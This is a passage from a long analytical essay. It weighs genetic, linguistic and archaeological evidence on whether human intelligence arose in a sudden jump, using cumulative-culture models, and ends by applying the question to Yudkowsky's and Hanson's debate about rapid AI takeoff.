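Hominin brains began their main growth about two million years ago. ARHGAP11B arose about three million years earlier, although its crucial one-letter mutation may have come much later. SRGAP2C fits the timing best, but many other mutations must have arisen in the same few hundred thousand years. The spread of dates suggests that several genes contributed at different times. Any one of them could still have caused a noticeable step, but none of the experiments shows how large its effect was in a hominin.

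### Fast-changing DNA

Regulatory changes are far more numerous. Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that stayed almost the same in other animals but changed quickly in humans. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (2025) counts about 3,000 of them, with an average length of 260 letters and 96 per cent outside protein-coding DNA. In mice, the human version of one enhancer, HARE5, made progenitors multiply more and produced a larger cortex with more densely packed neurons. The 2025 paper links another enhancer to cognitive flexibility.

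Researchers can now test many of these regions in cells by switching off the human version and its chimpanzee counterpart. *So Fragile, So Human* (2026) reports that some regions control genes differently in the two species. One human variant made a gene called SOCS2 more active and helped neurons grow longer branches. This tiny change had a clear effect on neurons in a dish, but the result doesn't show that it affects intelligence.

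*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* lengthened the list of candidates to 3,268 regions that changed unusually fast on the human branch, from 1,581 in earlier, incomplete genomes. Many of these regions are in repetitive DNA that older methods could not read. Some changes near ADCYAP1, a gene linked to vocal learning, accompany lower activity of the gene in the part of the human cortex that controls speech. The gene is also less active in the brain cells that songbirds use to sing.

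*Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification* (2025) added more human genomes to distinguish changes that all humans share from those that vary among living people.

Fast genetic change isn't necessarily useful. *Interrogating the Regulatory Function of HAQERs during Human Cortical Development* (2025) found that some of the new regulatory DNA spread partly through biased gene conversion, a quirk of DNA repair that favours the letters G and C whether or not they benefit the animal. *The trait-specific timing of accelerated genomic change in the human lineage* (2025) links various sets of fast-changing regions to breathing and metabolism as well as to the brain. Even if only one in a hundred of the 3,268 regions mattered for intelligence, there would be more than 30 contributing changes. Such a list makes a polygenic history more plausible, but one change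 could still have mattered far more than the rest.

### FOXP2, the supposed language gene

For years, the most famous candidate was FOXP2. Members of the British KE family have a mutation in this gene that causes severe problems with speech and language. The normal human protein differs from the chimpanzee's by two amino acids. In 2002, Enard and colleagues reported signs of a selective sweep around the gene within the last 200,000 years. In a sweep, a beneficial mutation spreads so quickly that it carries neighbouring DNA with it, leaving unusually little variation there. It looked as if a mutation for speech had spread through the population at about the time our species appeared.

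The hypothesis began to weaken when researchers read DNA from our extinct relatives. *From fossils to mind* (2023) notes that Neanderthals and Denisovans, a related group, had the same two changes in the protein. The changes are therefore probably older than our species. One of these changes also arose independently in some carnivores and bats, according to *FOXP2*, a 2013 review.

Atkinson and colleagues then searched hundreds of genomes from around the world and did not find the sweep (*No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, 2018). They traced the original signal to the mix of people sampled. Populations outside Africa descend from small groups that later grew rapidly, which can leave a pattern much like a sweep. Atkinson told Nature News that the situation was "a lot more complicated than the very clean story" in textbooks (*Diverse genome study upends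 understanding of how language evolved*, 2018).

FOXP2 still matters for speech, according to TheScienceBreaker's *Overturning the hypothesis for how humans evolved language*. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* (2016) reports that giving mice the two human changes to the gene alters their learning and the connections between their neurons. But the KE mutation shows only that speech needs a working copy of the gene, not that a change in the gene created speech. Common variants of FOXP2 also seem to make little difference among living people. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* (2016) tested 13 of them in 812 people and found no link with language ability.

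### The case for a single step

In their book *Why Only Us* (2016), the linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick set out the best-known theory of a single decisive mutation. They propose that a mutation gave one human the ability to build nested phrases. Their theory never depended on FOXP2, because it concerns this ability rather than speech. *Neanderthal language?* (2013) argues that FOXP2 mainly helps to turn language into speech.

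They call the operation behind it Merge. It combines two items into a set. *The* and *apples* become {the, apples}, and adding *ate* gives {ate, {the, apples}}. Merge can be applied again to each result, so a few thousand words yield an unlimited number of sentences. It can also take an item from inside a phrase and combine it with the whole phrase. In "Guess what boys eat", *what* comes before *boys eat* but is also the object of *eat*. One simple operation therefore explains two features of language that seem unrelated, its unlimited number of sentences and the double role of words like *what*.

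*How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and Berwick, 2014) gives several reasons to think that Merge appeared suddenly. No other species clearly has it, not even chimpanzees that have learned signs. Any healthy child can learn any human language, so the ability doesn't seem to have changed since human populations separated. Symbolic objects appear only well after our species does. Most of what language requires, such as hearing the difference between *b* and *p*, may have existed long before, so one addition might have been enough. Berwick and Chomsky's main argument is that an operation either has a limit or does not, so there can be "no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield".

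Children from every population can learn any human language, which shows that Merge is older than the separation of living populations, but not how many steps produced it. Bolhuis and colleagues also point to the fast evolution of finches' beaks and of adults' ability to digest milk. Those examples show that selection can work quickly, but not that one mutation can create a complex mental ability. The argument about infinity is harder to answer, because the idea of half an unlimited operation does seem contradictory.

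### Is there such a thing as half of Merge?

Martins and Boeckx (*Language evolution and complexity considerations*, 2019) reply that even if what a brain does is simple to describe, the biological change behind it need not have been simple. Counting and walking on two legs also seem hard to divide in half, yet nobody concludes that each came from one mutation. The circuits and memory that a brain needs to carry out Merge could have developed in stages.

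Martins and Boeckx sketch a two-step history to show that even the description does not require a single step. Merge would first have combined only separate items, which allows one phrase to sit inside another. Later it would also have combined a phrase with one of its own parts. They connect this second step with sentences whose grammatical links cross, as in Swiss German. Keeping track of crossing links takes more memory.

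Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, reject this history. They argue that plain Merge is simpler than either restricted version, since each adds a rule about which items may combine. They also point out that ordinary sentences without crossing links, such as "Where are you going?", often combine a phrase with one of its own parts.

Berwick and Chomsky's objections seriously weaken the two-step history, but Martins and Boeckx had offered it only as an illustration. Berwick and Chomsky also agree that the simplicity of an operation does not, in general, show how many steps it took to evolve, and that many steps must have come before Merge. Their remaining claim is narrower, that the last step was indivisible and that nobody has given a good reason to divide it.

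*Minimalism in the Light of Biology* (2019) argues that combining two items, repeating the operation without limit and moving parts of phrases are separate properties, so they could have evolved separately. An animal that could combine two calls into a unit but go no further would be good evidence for this. Suzuki and Matsumoto reported this ability in Japanese tits, but Beckers, Huybregts and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for language syntax in songbird vocalizations*, think that the birds simply respond differently to different calls.

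### One large mutation or several smaller ones

Berwick and Chomsky also argued that there was too little time for several mutations to spread. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues tested this claim in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020). They accepted the theory's assumptions, including a period of about 100,000 years and a breeding population of at most about 15,000. They separated the chance that a mutation occurs from the chance that it then spreads to everyone.

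Let *s* be the advantage of the mutation, so that its carriers have 1 + *s* times as many offspring as others. Unless the population or the advantage is very small, the chance that a new mutation spreads to everyone is about

1 − e^(−2s / (2 + s))

Beneficial mutations usually disappear because their first few carriers happen to leave no descendants who inherit them. Mutations with large advantages do much better at this stage. A mutation that doubles the number of offspring (*s* = 1) succeeds 49 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for one with a 10 per cent advantage and 1 per cent for one with a 1 per cent advantage.

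They are also much rarer. De Boer and colleagues used a standard theory in which the chance that a beneficial mutation has an advantage of at least *s* is

e^(−αs)

They set α at 30, which makes the average advantage about 3 per cent. About one beneficial mutation in 20 would have an advantage of 10 per cent or more, but only one in ten trillion would double the number of offspring. A mutation that doubled the number of offspring would be five times as likely to spread as one with a 10 per cent advantage, which is far too little to offset its rarity.

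The researchers then simulated how a population might reach a total advantage of 100 per cent. It took several mutations, and nearly every run included at least one with an advantage of 10 to 40 per cent. By their formulas, the average successful mutation adds about 6 per cent, so reaching the total would take about 16 mutations. Several mutations can spread at once, so the limited time is not a serious obstacle. If one dies out, a similar one will probably occur later.

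The result depends heavily on α, whose value comes from a small set of mutations in a virus. Those data suggested an average advantage of 2 to 3 per cent, and the researchers chose an average slightly above that range to avoid a bias against large mutations. If α were 10, one beneficial mutation in 22,000 would double the number of offspring, instead of one in ten trillion. Nobody knows the right value for early humans, or whether very large mutations follow the same formula.

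Berwick and Chomsky assume that Merge first helped people to think, not to communicate, which makes the single-step theory more plausible. If Merge had been useful only for talking, the first person with the mutation would have had nobody to talk to, and the mutation would have been far less likely to spread.

A more basic limitation is that the calculation concerns offspring, not intelligence. A single-step theory doesn't need the enormous reproductive advantage that de Boer and colleagues take it to imply. Suppose the mutation that produced Merge greatly changed how its first carrier thought but raised the number of surviving children by only 10 per cent. In this model, it would be a fairly ordinary beneficial mutation and could become common within a few hundred generations. The calculation is therefore strong evidence against a sudden doubling of reproductive success, but much weaker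 evidence against a sudden gain in ability.

The genetic evidence is a bigger problem for the single-step theory, because nobody has identified the mutation. Martins and Boeckx know of no case in which one mutation produced a new behaviour, and they describe each important gene as one part of a network. In the most plausible version of the theory, many earlier changes built almost all of a system and one mutation completed it. The first person with Merge might then have been able to do something that neither parent could, but the parents would already have had most of what distinguished that person from a chimpanzee.

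## Stone tools and the build-up of culture

A population can know much more than any of its members could have worked out alone. Most of the artefacts archaeologists dig up come from methods that many people shared, so they would probably never know if a mutation had made one person far more intelligent than everyone else.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich illustrate this in *The cultural niche* (2011) with John Franklin's Arctic expedition. In 1848 the crews abandoned their two icebound ships near King William Island and all died, although Inuit had lived in the region for centuries. The sailors were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, but nobody had taught them how to hunt seals through the ice, build snow houses or sew warm enough clothes. Their lack of knowledge wasn't the only cause, since disease and the size of the party also contributed to the disaster.

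People can reinvent the simplest stone tools by themselves. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) gave 28 people who had never learned to make stone tools a task that required a sharp edge, and between them they came up with all four of the earliest known stoneworking techniques. The participants had used knives all their lives, so an early hominin might have found the task harder. But the result means an ancient tool is good evidence of cumulative culture only if it is too complicated for one individual to invent.

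### Counting the steps

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to find out when toolmaking passed that point. They broke each way of making a tool into steps, such as rotating the core (the stone the toolmaker chips), grinding its edge, or pressing flakes off instead of striking them. According to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*, their sample was 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites.

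*The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022) contains an earlier version of the study and explains the counting in detail. Paige listed 33 possible steps and checked published descriptions of each site for signs of them. The total is the number of different techniques, so knocking off 200 flakes in the same way adds no more to the total than knocking off two.

| Site | Approximate age (years) | Steps |
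|---|---|---|
| Lomekwi, Kenya | 3.3 million | 2 |
| Gona, Ethiopia | 2.6 million | 3 |
| Nyabusosi, Uganda | 1.8 million | 7 |
| Boxgrove, England | 500,000 | 9 |
| Sujala, Finland | 10,000 | 19 |

The researchers then needed to know how many steps toolmakers could manage without cumulative culture. They used three kinds of evidence:

- **Other primates.** Chimpanzees in the Ivory Coast crack nuts in two steps, using a hammer and an anvil. Chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo fish for termites with brush-tipped sticks, which take up to six steps to make and maintain.
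- **Random flaking.** Moore and Perston (2016) chipped stones by choosing at random where to strike next, with no final shape in mind. Some of the results looked like handaxes or like cores that a toolmaker had carefully prepared. The longest sequence they reproduced had five steps.
- **Beginners.** The 2024 study added experiments in which people with no experience of stoneworking made tools.

According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), these baselines ranged from one to six steps. Until 1.8 million years ago, hominin toolmaking stayed within that range. From then until about 600,000 years ago, sequences had four to seven steps, so they overlapped with the baselines and slightly exceeded them. After that, they had between five and 18. (The count of 19 for the Finnish site comes from the dissertation and from Scientific American's *Humans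 Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*.)

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. In his dissertation, Paige had argued from much the same evidence for an earlier date, because the seven steps at Nyabusosi are one more than the chimpanzees' six. In the later study, he and Perreault applied a stricter test, looking for when tools became significantly more complex than the baselines. But young chimpanzees take years to learn to make the brush-tipped sticks, and few master the whole process. If the sticks are themselves a product of cumulative culture, the baseline is too high and hominins may have passed the true limit earlier.

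Other evidence also points to the period after about 750,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* notes that the later handaxes are very hard to make without instruction, and that people began to attach stone points to wooden handles, which required preparing and joining several parts. Paige cites an estimate that a modern person would need spoken teaching and more than a hundred hours of practice to make handaxes like those from Boxgrove.

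The step counts give a rough estimate of the size of a jump. The longest known sequence grew from two steps 3.3 million years ago to nine about 500,000 years ago, or 2.5 steps per million years. It reached 15 before the end of the Ice Age. At the earlier rate, the six extra steps would have taken 2.4 million years, but they took less than half a million, so the jump is about 1.9 million years. That is almost twice the figure for the best candidate for a jump in hominin brain volume.

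This estimate treats every step as equal, which is hard to defend. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* argues that a method's complexity depends on how closely its parts are linked. Preparing the edge of a core before striking it adds only one element but increases the number of nested levels of action from four to six. Counting steps could therefore understate an important change.

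The counts also depend on how archaeologists describe their finds. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* (2025) suggests that some variation between sites in Israel arises because research groups define "prepared cores" differently. Paige adds that a layer of stone debris can build up over generations, so archaeologists may combine the techniques of several unrelated groups into one sequence that nobody used.

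### Was there a revolution 50,000 years ago?

The best-known claim of a sudden change in human behaviour dates the change much later. The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that people who looked like us lived in Africa for a long time without behaving like us. He proposed that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago improved their brains, perhaps by making full language possible. This would explain why art, ornaments and bone tools became common, why stone tools became more varied, and why modern humans soon spread across Eurasia. Books by Jared Diamond and Yuval Harari brought the idea to a wide public, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition with Eleanor Scerri Manuel Will*.

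In *The revolution that wasn't*, McBrearty and Brooks (2000) replied that archaeologists had focused too much on Europe. Modern humans arrived there from elsewhere and replaced the Neanderthals, so a change of population looked like a sudden change in ability. McBrearty and Brooks found many of the supposedly new behaviours in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, scattered among sites far apart in space and time. Barbed bone points from Katanda, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, are about 90,000 years old. Later finds strengthened their case by showing that people at Blombos Cave in South Africa engraved patterns on ochre and made shell beads more than 70,000 years ago.

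Klein answered that many of the early finds are isolated, poorly dated or open to other interpretations, and that such behaviour became routine only after 50,000 years ago. He had a point about rarity, since a few beads at one site do not show that everyone at the time wore them. But if even a few of the early finds are genuine, a later mutation cannot have made the behaviour possible for the first time.

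In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed the African evidence region by region. They rejected the ideas that modern behaviour arrived as a package, that it built up gradually across the whole continent, and that it followed directly from a change in the brain. Innovations appeared at different times in different regions, lasted for different periods and sometimes disappeared. In southern Africa, for example, people made large numbers of small, blunt-backed blades about 65,000 years ago and had largely stopped several thousand years later. Scerri and Will think that people throughout this period had similar mental abilities, and that population size and contact between groups did much to determine what they made.

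Their conclusion counts against McBrearty and Brooks, because it replaces a smooth build-up with many local gains and losses. It counts more heavily against Klein, because if a mutation had made modern behaviour possible, the behaviour should not have appeared and disappeared before that mutation.

Genetic evidence also makes it harder to attribute the human capacity for language and art to a mutation 50,000 years ago. Some populations in southern Africa began to separate from other people more than 200,000 years ago, yet their descendants have the same capacity as everyone else. The mutation would have had to reach all of them later through interbreeding. The gene FOXP2 once looked like a candidate, until geneticists found that Neanderthals had the same version as modern humans.

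Evidence from Neanderthals also weakens the idea that modern humans had a unique way of thinking. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* reports that João Zilhão and Francesco d'Errico point to Neanderthal pigments, pierced beads and burials, evidence that Tattersall and colleagues do not consider conclusive. The step counts are less open to interpretation. In Paige's sample, Neanderthals and their close relatives made tools in 9 to 13 steps, with a median of 10.5, while modern humans before the end of the Ice Age used 7 to 15, with a median of 10. These figures come from only 17 sequences, so they could miss a modest difference, but they show no sign of a large one.

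Longrich, in *When did humans evolve to become fully human?*, suggests that brains may have become modern long before culture did. This would reconcile the dates, because fossils and genes are evidence about brains, while artefacts are evidence about culture. The idea fits the evidence better than a late mutation does, but it does not explain why culture took so long to change.

### How preservation and population size can imitate a jump

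Part of the answer may be that culture changed earlier, in materials that have since rotted. Adovasio and colleagues (2007) report that where plant remains survive, fibre artefacts outnumber stone tools by about 20 to 1. Paige notes that the oldest wooden spears come from waterlogged sites in northern Europe, and that sites of that age nearer the equator probably lack such conditions. African hominins could have made equally good spears much earlier without any surviving. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that cumulative culture may have begun before 600,000 years ago, with ropes, nets or wooden structures.

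The same problem affects evidence of symbolic thought. Stibbard-Hawkes examined the possessions of three living African hunter-gatherer groups. They own few objects, most of which would soon decay, and those that would last carry little symbolic meaning. Their minds are plainly modern, but an archaeologist who dug up their camps thousands of years from now might conclude otherwise. A lack of ancient art is therefore weak evidence that people were unable to make it.

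Even for stone, later periods have many more known sites. Paige's dissertation has 12 toolmaking sequences from before 770,000 years ago and 44 from after. The longest of 44 sequences will usually be longer than the longest of 12, even if toolmaking had not changed. This exaggerates the jump of 1.9 million years. The median is much less sensitive to sample size, and it rose from five steps to ten by the later Ice Age, so the increase itself was probably real.

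The timing is less certain. Paige assumed that complexity grew at one rate and then another, and estimated when the rate changed. His first estimate was between 40,000 and 740,000 years ago. Allowing for errors in dates and step counts extended the range back to 2.7 million years ago. When he also reduced the number of recent sites to match the number of earlier ones, the range covered almost the whole record, although the past million years remained the most likely period. A separate count of the kinds of tools and cores at 1,195 sites gave no clear date even before these corrections.

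The date when a technology first appeared is similarly uncertain. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) estimates from the spacing of known sites that hominins began to make flaked stone tools about 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before the oldest known examples.

Population size can produce a genuine jump in culture with no change in individual ability. Henrich (2004) showed how in a model where each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most learners end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake. The larger the group, the better its best learner is likely to be. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is

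change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here *N* is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much the copies vary. If α is eight times β, skill improves in groups of more than about 1,670 people and declines in smaller ones. If the skill is a little harder to copy, so that α is nine times β, the critical number rises to about 4,550. A population that slowly grew past the critical number would go from losing skill to gaining it, even if nobody became a better learner.

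Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas separated from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The islanders, who numbered only a few thousand, later gave up bone tools and several other technologies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still presents Tasmania as a well-known example of cultural loss. But critics have suggested that the Tasmanians stopped making some of these things because they no longer needed them.

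Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) used similar reasoning to explain the supposed revolution, according to Evolving Thoughts' *Cultural evolution and population density*. They proposed that people were fully modern by 160,000 to 200,000 years ago, and that complex culture lasted only where populations were dense enough and in regular contact. If one group forgot how to make something, it could relearn it from its neighbours. They estimated from genetic data that Europe around 45,000 years ago was about as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa had been when similar behaviour appeared there.

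Studies of recent societies have given conflicting results on whether larger populations have more complex tools. Kline and Boyd (2010) compared fishing tools on ten Pacific islands or island groups and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. Collard, Kemery and Banks (2005) compared 20 groups of hunter-gatherers and found no link between population size and toolkit complexity. The best predictor of complexity was the risk of running out of food. People in harsh climates seem to make elaborate tools because they need them, so need may matter as much as population size. Population size is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for some of the African gains and losses.

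### A simple model of accumulation

A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates how changes in learning can have a disproportionate effect on culture.

Suppose that a group invents *i* new skills in each generation and keeps each existing skill with probability *f*, the transmission fidelity. If the stock of skills is *S*, the next generation has

*f* × *S* + *i*

The stock stops changing when the number of skills lost, (1 − *f*) × *S*, equals the number invented. It therefore settles at

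*S* = *i* / (1 − *f*)

If a group makes ten inventions per generation and fidelity is 0.90, its stock settles at 10 / 0.10, or 100 skills. With a fidelity of 0.99, the stock settles at 10 / 0.01, or 1,000 skills, ten times as many, though the group's members are no more inventive.

The change from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the proportion of skills lost in each generation from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and this tenfold cut in losses produces a tenfold increase in the stock of skills.

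The second case allows new skills to grow out of old ones. A people with both spears and string, for instance, can invent a harpoon on a line. If each existing skill yields an average of *c* new ones per generation, the next generation has

(*f* + *c*) × *S* + *i*

If *f* + *c* is less than 1, the stock still settles, now at *i* / (1 − *f* − *c*). When *f* + *c* exceeds 1, existing skills produce new ones faster than the group loses old ones, and the stock grows without limit. The table uses ten independent inventions per generation.

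| Fidelity (*f*) | New skills per existing skill (*c*) | *f* + *c* | Long-run stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 200 |
| 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1,000 |
| 0.96 | 0.05 | 1.01 | no limit |

Here a small improvement does have a large effect. Raising fidelity from 0.94 to 0.96 cuts losses by only a third, from 6 per cent to 4 per cent, but it lets a culture that would otherwise stay at 1,000 skills keep growing indefinitely.

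Even then, the stock grows slowly at first. It rises from 1,000 to 1,020 in the generation after fidelity reaches 0.96, and takes about 41 generations to double, which is roughly 1,000 years with generations of 25 years. Growth is slower still in the first case, where a group with 100 skills needs about 5,500 years to reach 900 after fidelity rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Both changes would look instantaneous in deposits that archaeologists can date only to the nearest 10,000 years. Each would also count as an enormous jump, because the earlier rate of growth was zero.

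The same model can include population size through its effect on fidelity. Suppose that each person who knows a skill has a 20 per cent chance of passing it on. If ten people know it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent, and if 20 people know it, the chance is nearly 99 per cent. Doubling the number of people who know each skill therefore raises the stock in the first case from about 93 skills to about 870, even if no one becomes a better teacher.

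In reality, the stock cannot grow for ever, because people have limited time to learn and limited memory. Specialisation raised those limits, and so did writing much later. The model also treats every skill as equally useful and equally easy to lose, but people who forgot how to make fire would lose many other skills as well. Inventions may also come in clusters. In a model by Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), a rare breakthrough such as the first boat makes a burst of related inventions possible, and a change in the environment can wipe out many skills at once. Live Science's *'Sim' Culture* describes both patterns in the archaeological record, with accelerating growth in the number of tools and large losses.

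### Fidelity against invention

In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated a more detailed version of this process. Each simulated group began with two of ten possible basic skills. At each step, the group invented another basic skill, combined two skills it already had, modified one, or lost one. Less useful skills were more likely to disappear. The researchers varied the probabilities of the four events, ran each simulation for 5,000 steps, and calculated an overall score for how rich and complex the culture became.

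The probability of losing a skill explained 75 per cent of the variation in this score. Combination explained 30 per cent, and the invention of basic skills had no significant effect. (The percentages come from separate analyses, so they can add up to more than 100.) Culture accumulated only when losses made up no more than half of the events, and the score rose sharply as losses fell from 50 to 40 per cent of events.

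This threshold follows partly from the set-up. Every event other than a loss adds one skill, so when losses make up 60 per cent of events, the group loses skills faster than it gains them. At 40 per cent, it gains an average of one skill every five steps, or 1,000 over the whole simulation. A lower share of losses also means a higher share of creative events, so Lewis and Laland ran further simulations in which the rates varied independently. Loss still mattered most. The simulations therefore support the claim that fidelity can be decisive, but the exact threshold of 50 per cent has no meaning for real populations.

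In the simulations, as in the simple model, the stock of skills levelled off when most new skills were independent inventions and grew exponentially when most came from combining or modifying existing skills.

Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, reached a similar conclusion about growth but gave creativity a larger role. They argue that transmission alone cannot produce exponential growth, and that existing culture must also make people more creative. This effect corresponds to *c* in the simple model, where the stock levels off for any *f* below 1 if *c* is zero. They also suggest that greater individual creativity came before better learning, since better learning is of little use in a population that has nothing worth learning.

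We don't know which of the two mattered more in human evolution. Lewis and Laland acknowledge that nobody has measured transmission fidelity in different species or for different ways of learning, so *f* and *c* have no known values for chimpanzees, early hominins or ourselves. Children copy demonstrated solutions far more readily than apes do, which suggests that *f* rose on the human branch but doesn't show by how much or when.

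The earliest stone tools suggest that keeping a skill is not enough for culture to build up. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps between dated African sites with the oldest widespread kind of stone tools. They found none long enough to suggest that hominins had ever lost the knowledge. If hominins never lost it, they kept the skill for many thousands of generations while adding very little to it. But they may instead have lost it often and reinvented it quickly, as Snyder and colleagues' volunteers did, which would leave much the same record.

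### Why cumulative culture is rare

If better learning is so useful, it is odd that so few species have evolved it. *Why culture is common, but cumulative cultural evolution is rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) offers an explanation. Many animals learn from others in simple ways, for example by following them to food and then working out the rest alone. Learning a complicated skill by observation requires extra mental abilities, which take resources to develop and use. The first animal with them would gain almost nothing, because none of its companions would know anything complicated enough to be worth copying. Natural selection would therefore tend to remove these abilities before they became common, even though every animal in the group would benefit if they all had them.

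On this account, our ancestors must have either acquired the ability for some other reason, such as predicting what companions would do, or started with an unusual amount to learn. Enquist and colleagues suggest that creativity came first, which would meet the second condition. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) adds that accurate learning evolves when working things out alone is demanding and infrequent, and that it is more robust when skills are simple and problems easy. Such restrictive conditions could also explain why many species learn from one another but few build on what they learn.

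The argument makes a late, rapid take-off more plausible, because a lineage could stay just below the threshold for a long time. It doesn't require a leap in intelligence, since a slightly better memory or a longer childhood might have been enough to cross the threshold. Some AI forecasters see the same possibility in machines.

### Chimpanzees and bumblebees

Whether other animals have cumulative culture depends partly on the definition. Paige follows Mesoudi and Thornton in separating a core definition from an extended one. Under the core definition, a group only has to improve a behaviour and pass on the improvement. Some migrating animals qualify, because their routes become more efficient over generations. The extended definition requires chains of steps that depend on one another, different traditions in different groups, and new behaviours that combine elements from several traditions.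 Only humans clearly meet all these conditions.

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they cannot invent alone. Bridges and colleagues trained bumblebees to open a box in two steps. A bee had to push one tab aside, without any reward, before it could push another tab and reach sugar water. Without a demonstrator, untrained bees never solved the puzzle, even with up to 24 days of access. To train the demonstrators, the researchers had to temporarily reward the first step. But when 15 untrained bees each foraged alongside a demonstrator, five learned the whole sequence.

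Van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a machine that dispensed peanuts. To use it, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None of them succeeded in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the method.

Both experiments are strong evidence against the claim that only humans can learn behaviour too difficult for them to invent. They are weaker evidence of cumulative culture, because humans designed the solutions and taught the first animals. Neither the bees nor the chimpanzees added anything to what they had learned. A different chimpanzee might have found the solution without being taught, given more time.

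Wild chimpanzees provide some evidence of accumulation without human help. Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) compared chimpanzees' genes with their tool use across Africa. Populations that used several tools in sequence tended to have genetic links through past migration, as one would expect if such methods were rarely invented and spread from group to group. The links were much weaker for simple behaviours, which chimpanzees could more easily reinvent. But the evidence is indirect, since related populations may also live in similar places and face similar problems. *The origins of human cumulative culture* says there is no evidence so far of chimpanzees building up tools with more than three parts.

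If bees and chimpanzees can learn sequences they would not have invented, our ancestors probably did not have to evolve that ability from nothing. In the simple model, chimpanzees would have some fidelity and a little invention but fall well short of the threshold. The human lineage could then have crossed the threshold through small improvements in abilities it already shared with other animals.

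## From animals to AI: the argument and the replies

People who expect AI to advance in leaps rarely claim that some prehistoric child was far cleverer than both its parents. Their argument is about power, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A fairly small biological change turned an animal with abilities like a chimpanzee's into one that has been to the Moon.
2. AI development resembles evolution in whatever way made this possible.
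3. A fairly small improvement to an AI system may therefore make it vastly more capable.

Critics doubt that the change was small, that it was mainly biological, and that people build AI the way evolution built brains.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In late 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom", in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

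In one of them, *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, like the point at which a machine gets its last gear and becomes far more powerful. He said "lightly" because the two lineages have been apart long enough for many complex adaptations to evolve, so the gap could be the sum of a series of improvements. In another post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guessed at such a series, in which modelling other minds led to modelling one's own, which led to language, then politics, and then sexual selection for wit.

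He thought two observations favoured a threshold: human and chimpanzee brains have much the same anatomy, and artefacts suddenly became more sophisticated a few tens of thousands of years ago. Neuron counts have since supported the first observation. The case for a sudden change in artefacts is now weaker, because archaeologists have found evidence of many of the same behaviours much earlier in Africa.

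*Surprised by Brains* presents the argument as a dialogue between two observers who have never seen an intelligent animal. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with hominins, so they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. When a reader asked whether the dialogue was only a surface analogy, the reply was, "It is. If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." The dialogue illustrates how a reasonable extrapolation can fail badly, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

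Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, looked for firmer evidence in the growth of hominin brains. Animals have limited energy, and selection tends to divide it so that a little more would help the brain as much as the immune system. The human brain uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's supply. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19 per cent, and extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy would go to other parts of the body.

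Hominin brains grew, and Yudkowsky infers that better mental "algorithms" raised the benefit of additional brain tissue, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting (the Jevons paradox). He also argues that because the path from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not require a brain a hundred times as large, the record counts against theories in which every equal gain in intelligence requires several times as much hardware.

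The limit is sound, since the braincase grew only three- or fourfold. The inference about rising benefits is weaker, because brains would also grow if energy became easier to get, even if the benefit of extra tissue stayed the same. Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking made energy easier to get. In González-Forero's model, brains grew without any direct selection for larger ones. Yudkowsky himself allows that sexual selection could have rewarded slightly cleverer individuals out of proportion to what their cleverness achieved, and that the benefits may have levelled off recently. The smaller brains of people since the Ice Age would fit a levelling off.

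He has a second argument from the same fossils. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the one before, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it didn't. To the objection that selection for intelligence may have become stronger, he replies that each helpful mutation must still have brought a noticeable advantage. A mutation that raises the number of offspring by a small fraction *s*, if it spreads to everyone, takes about

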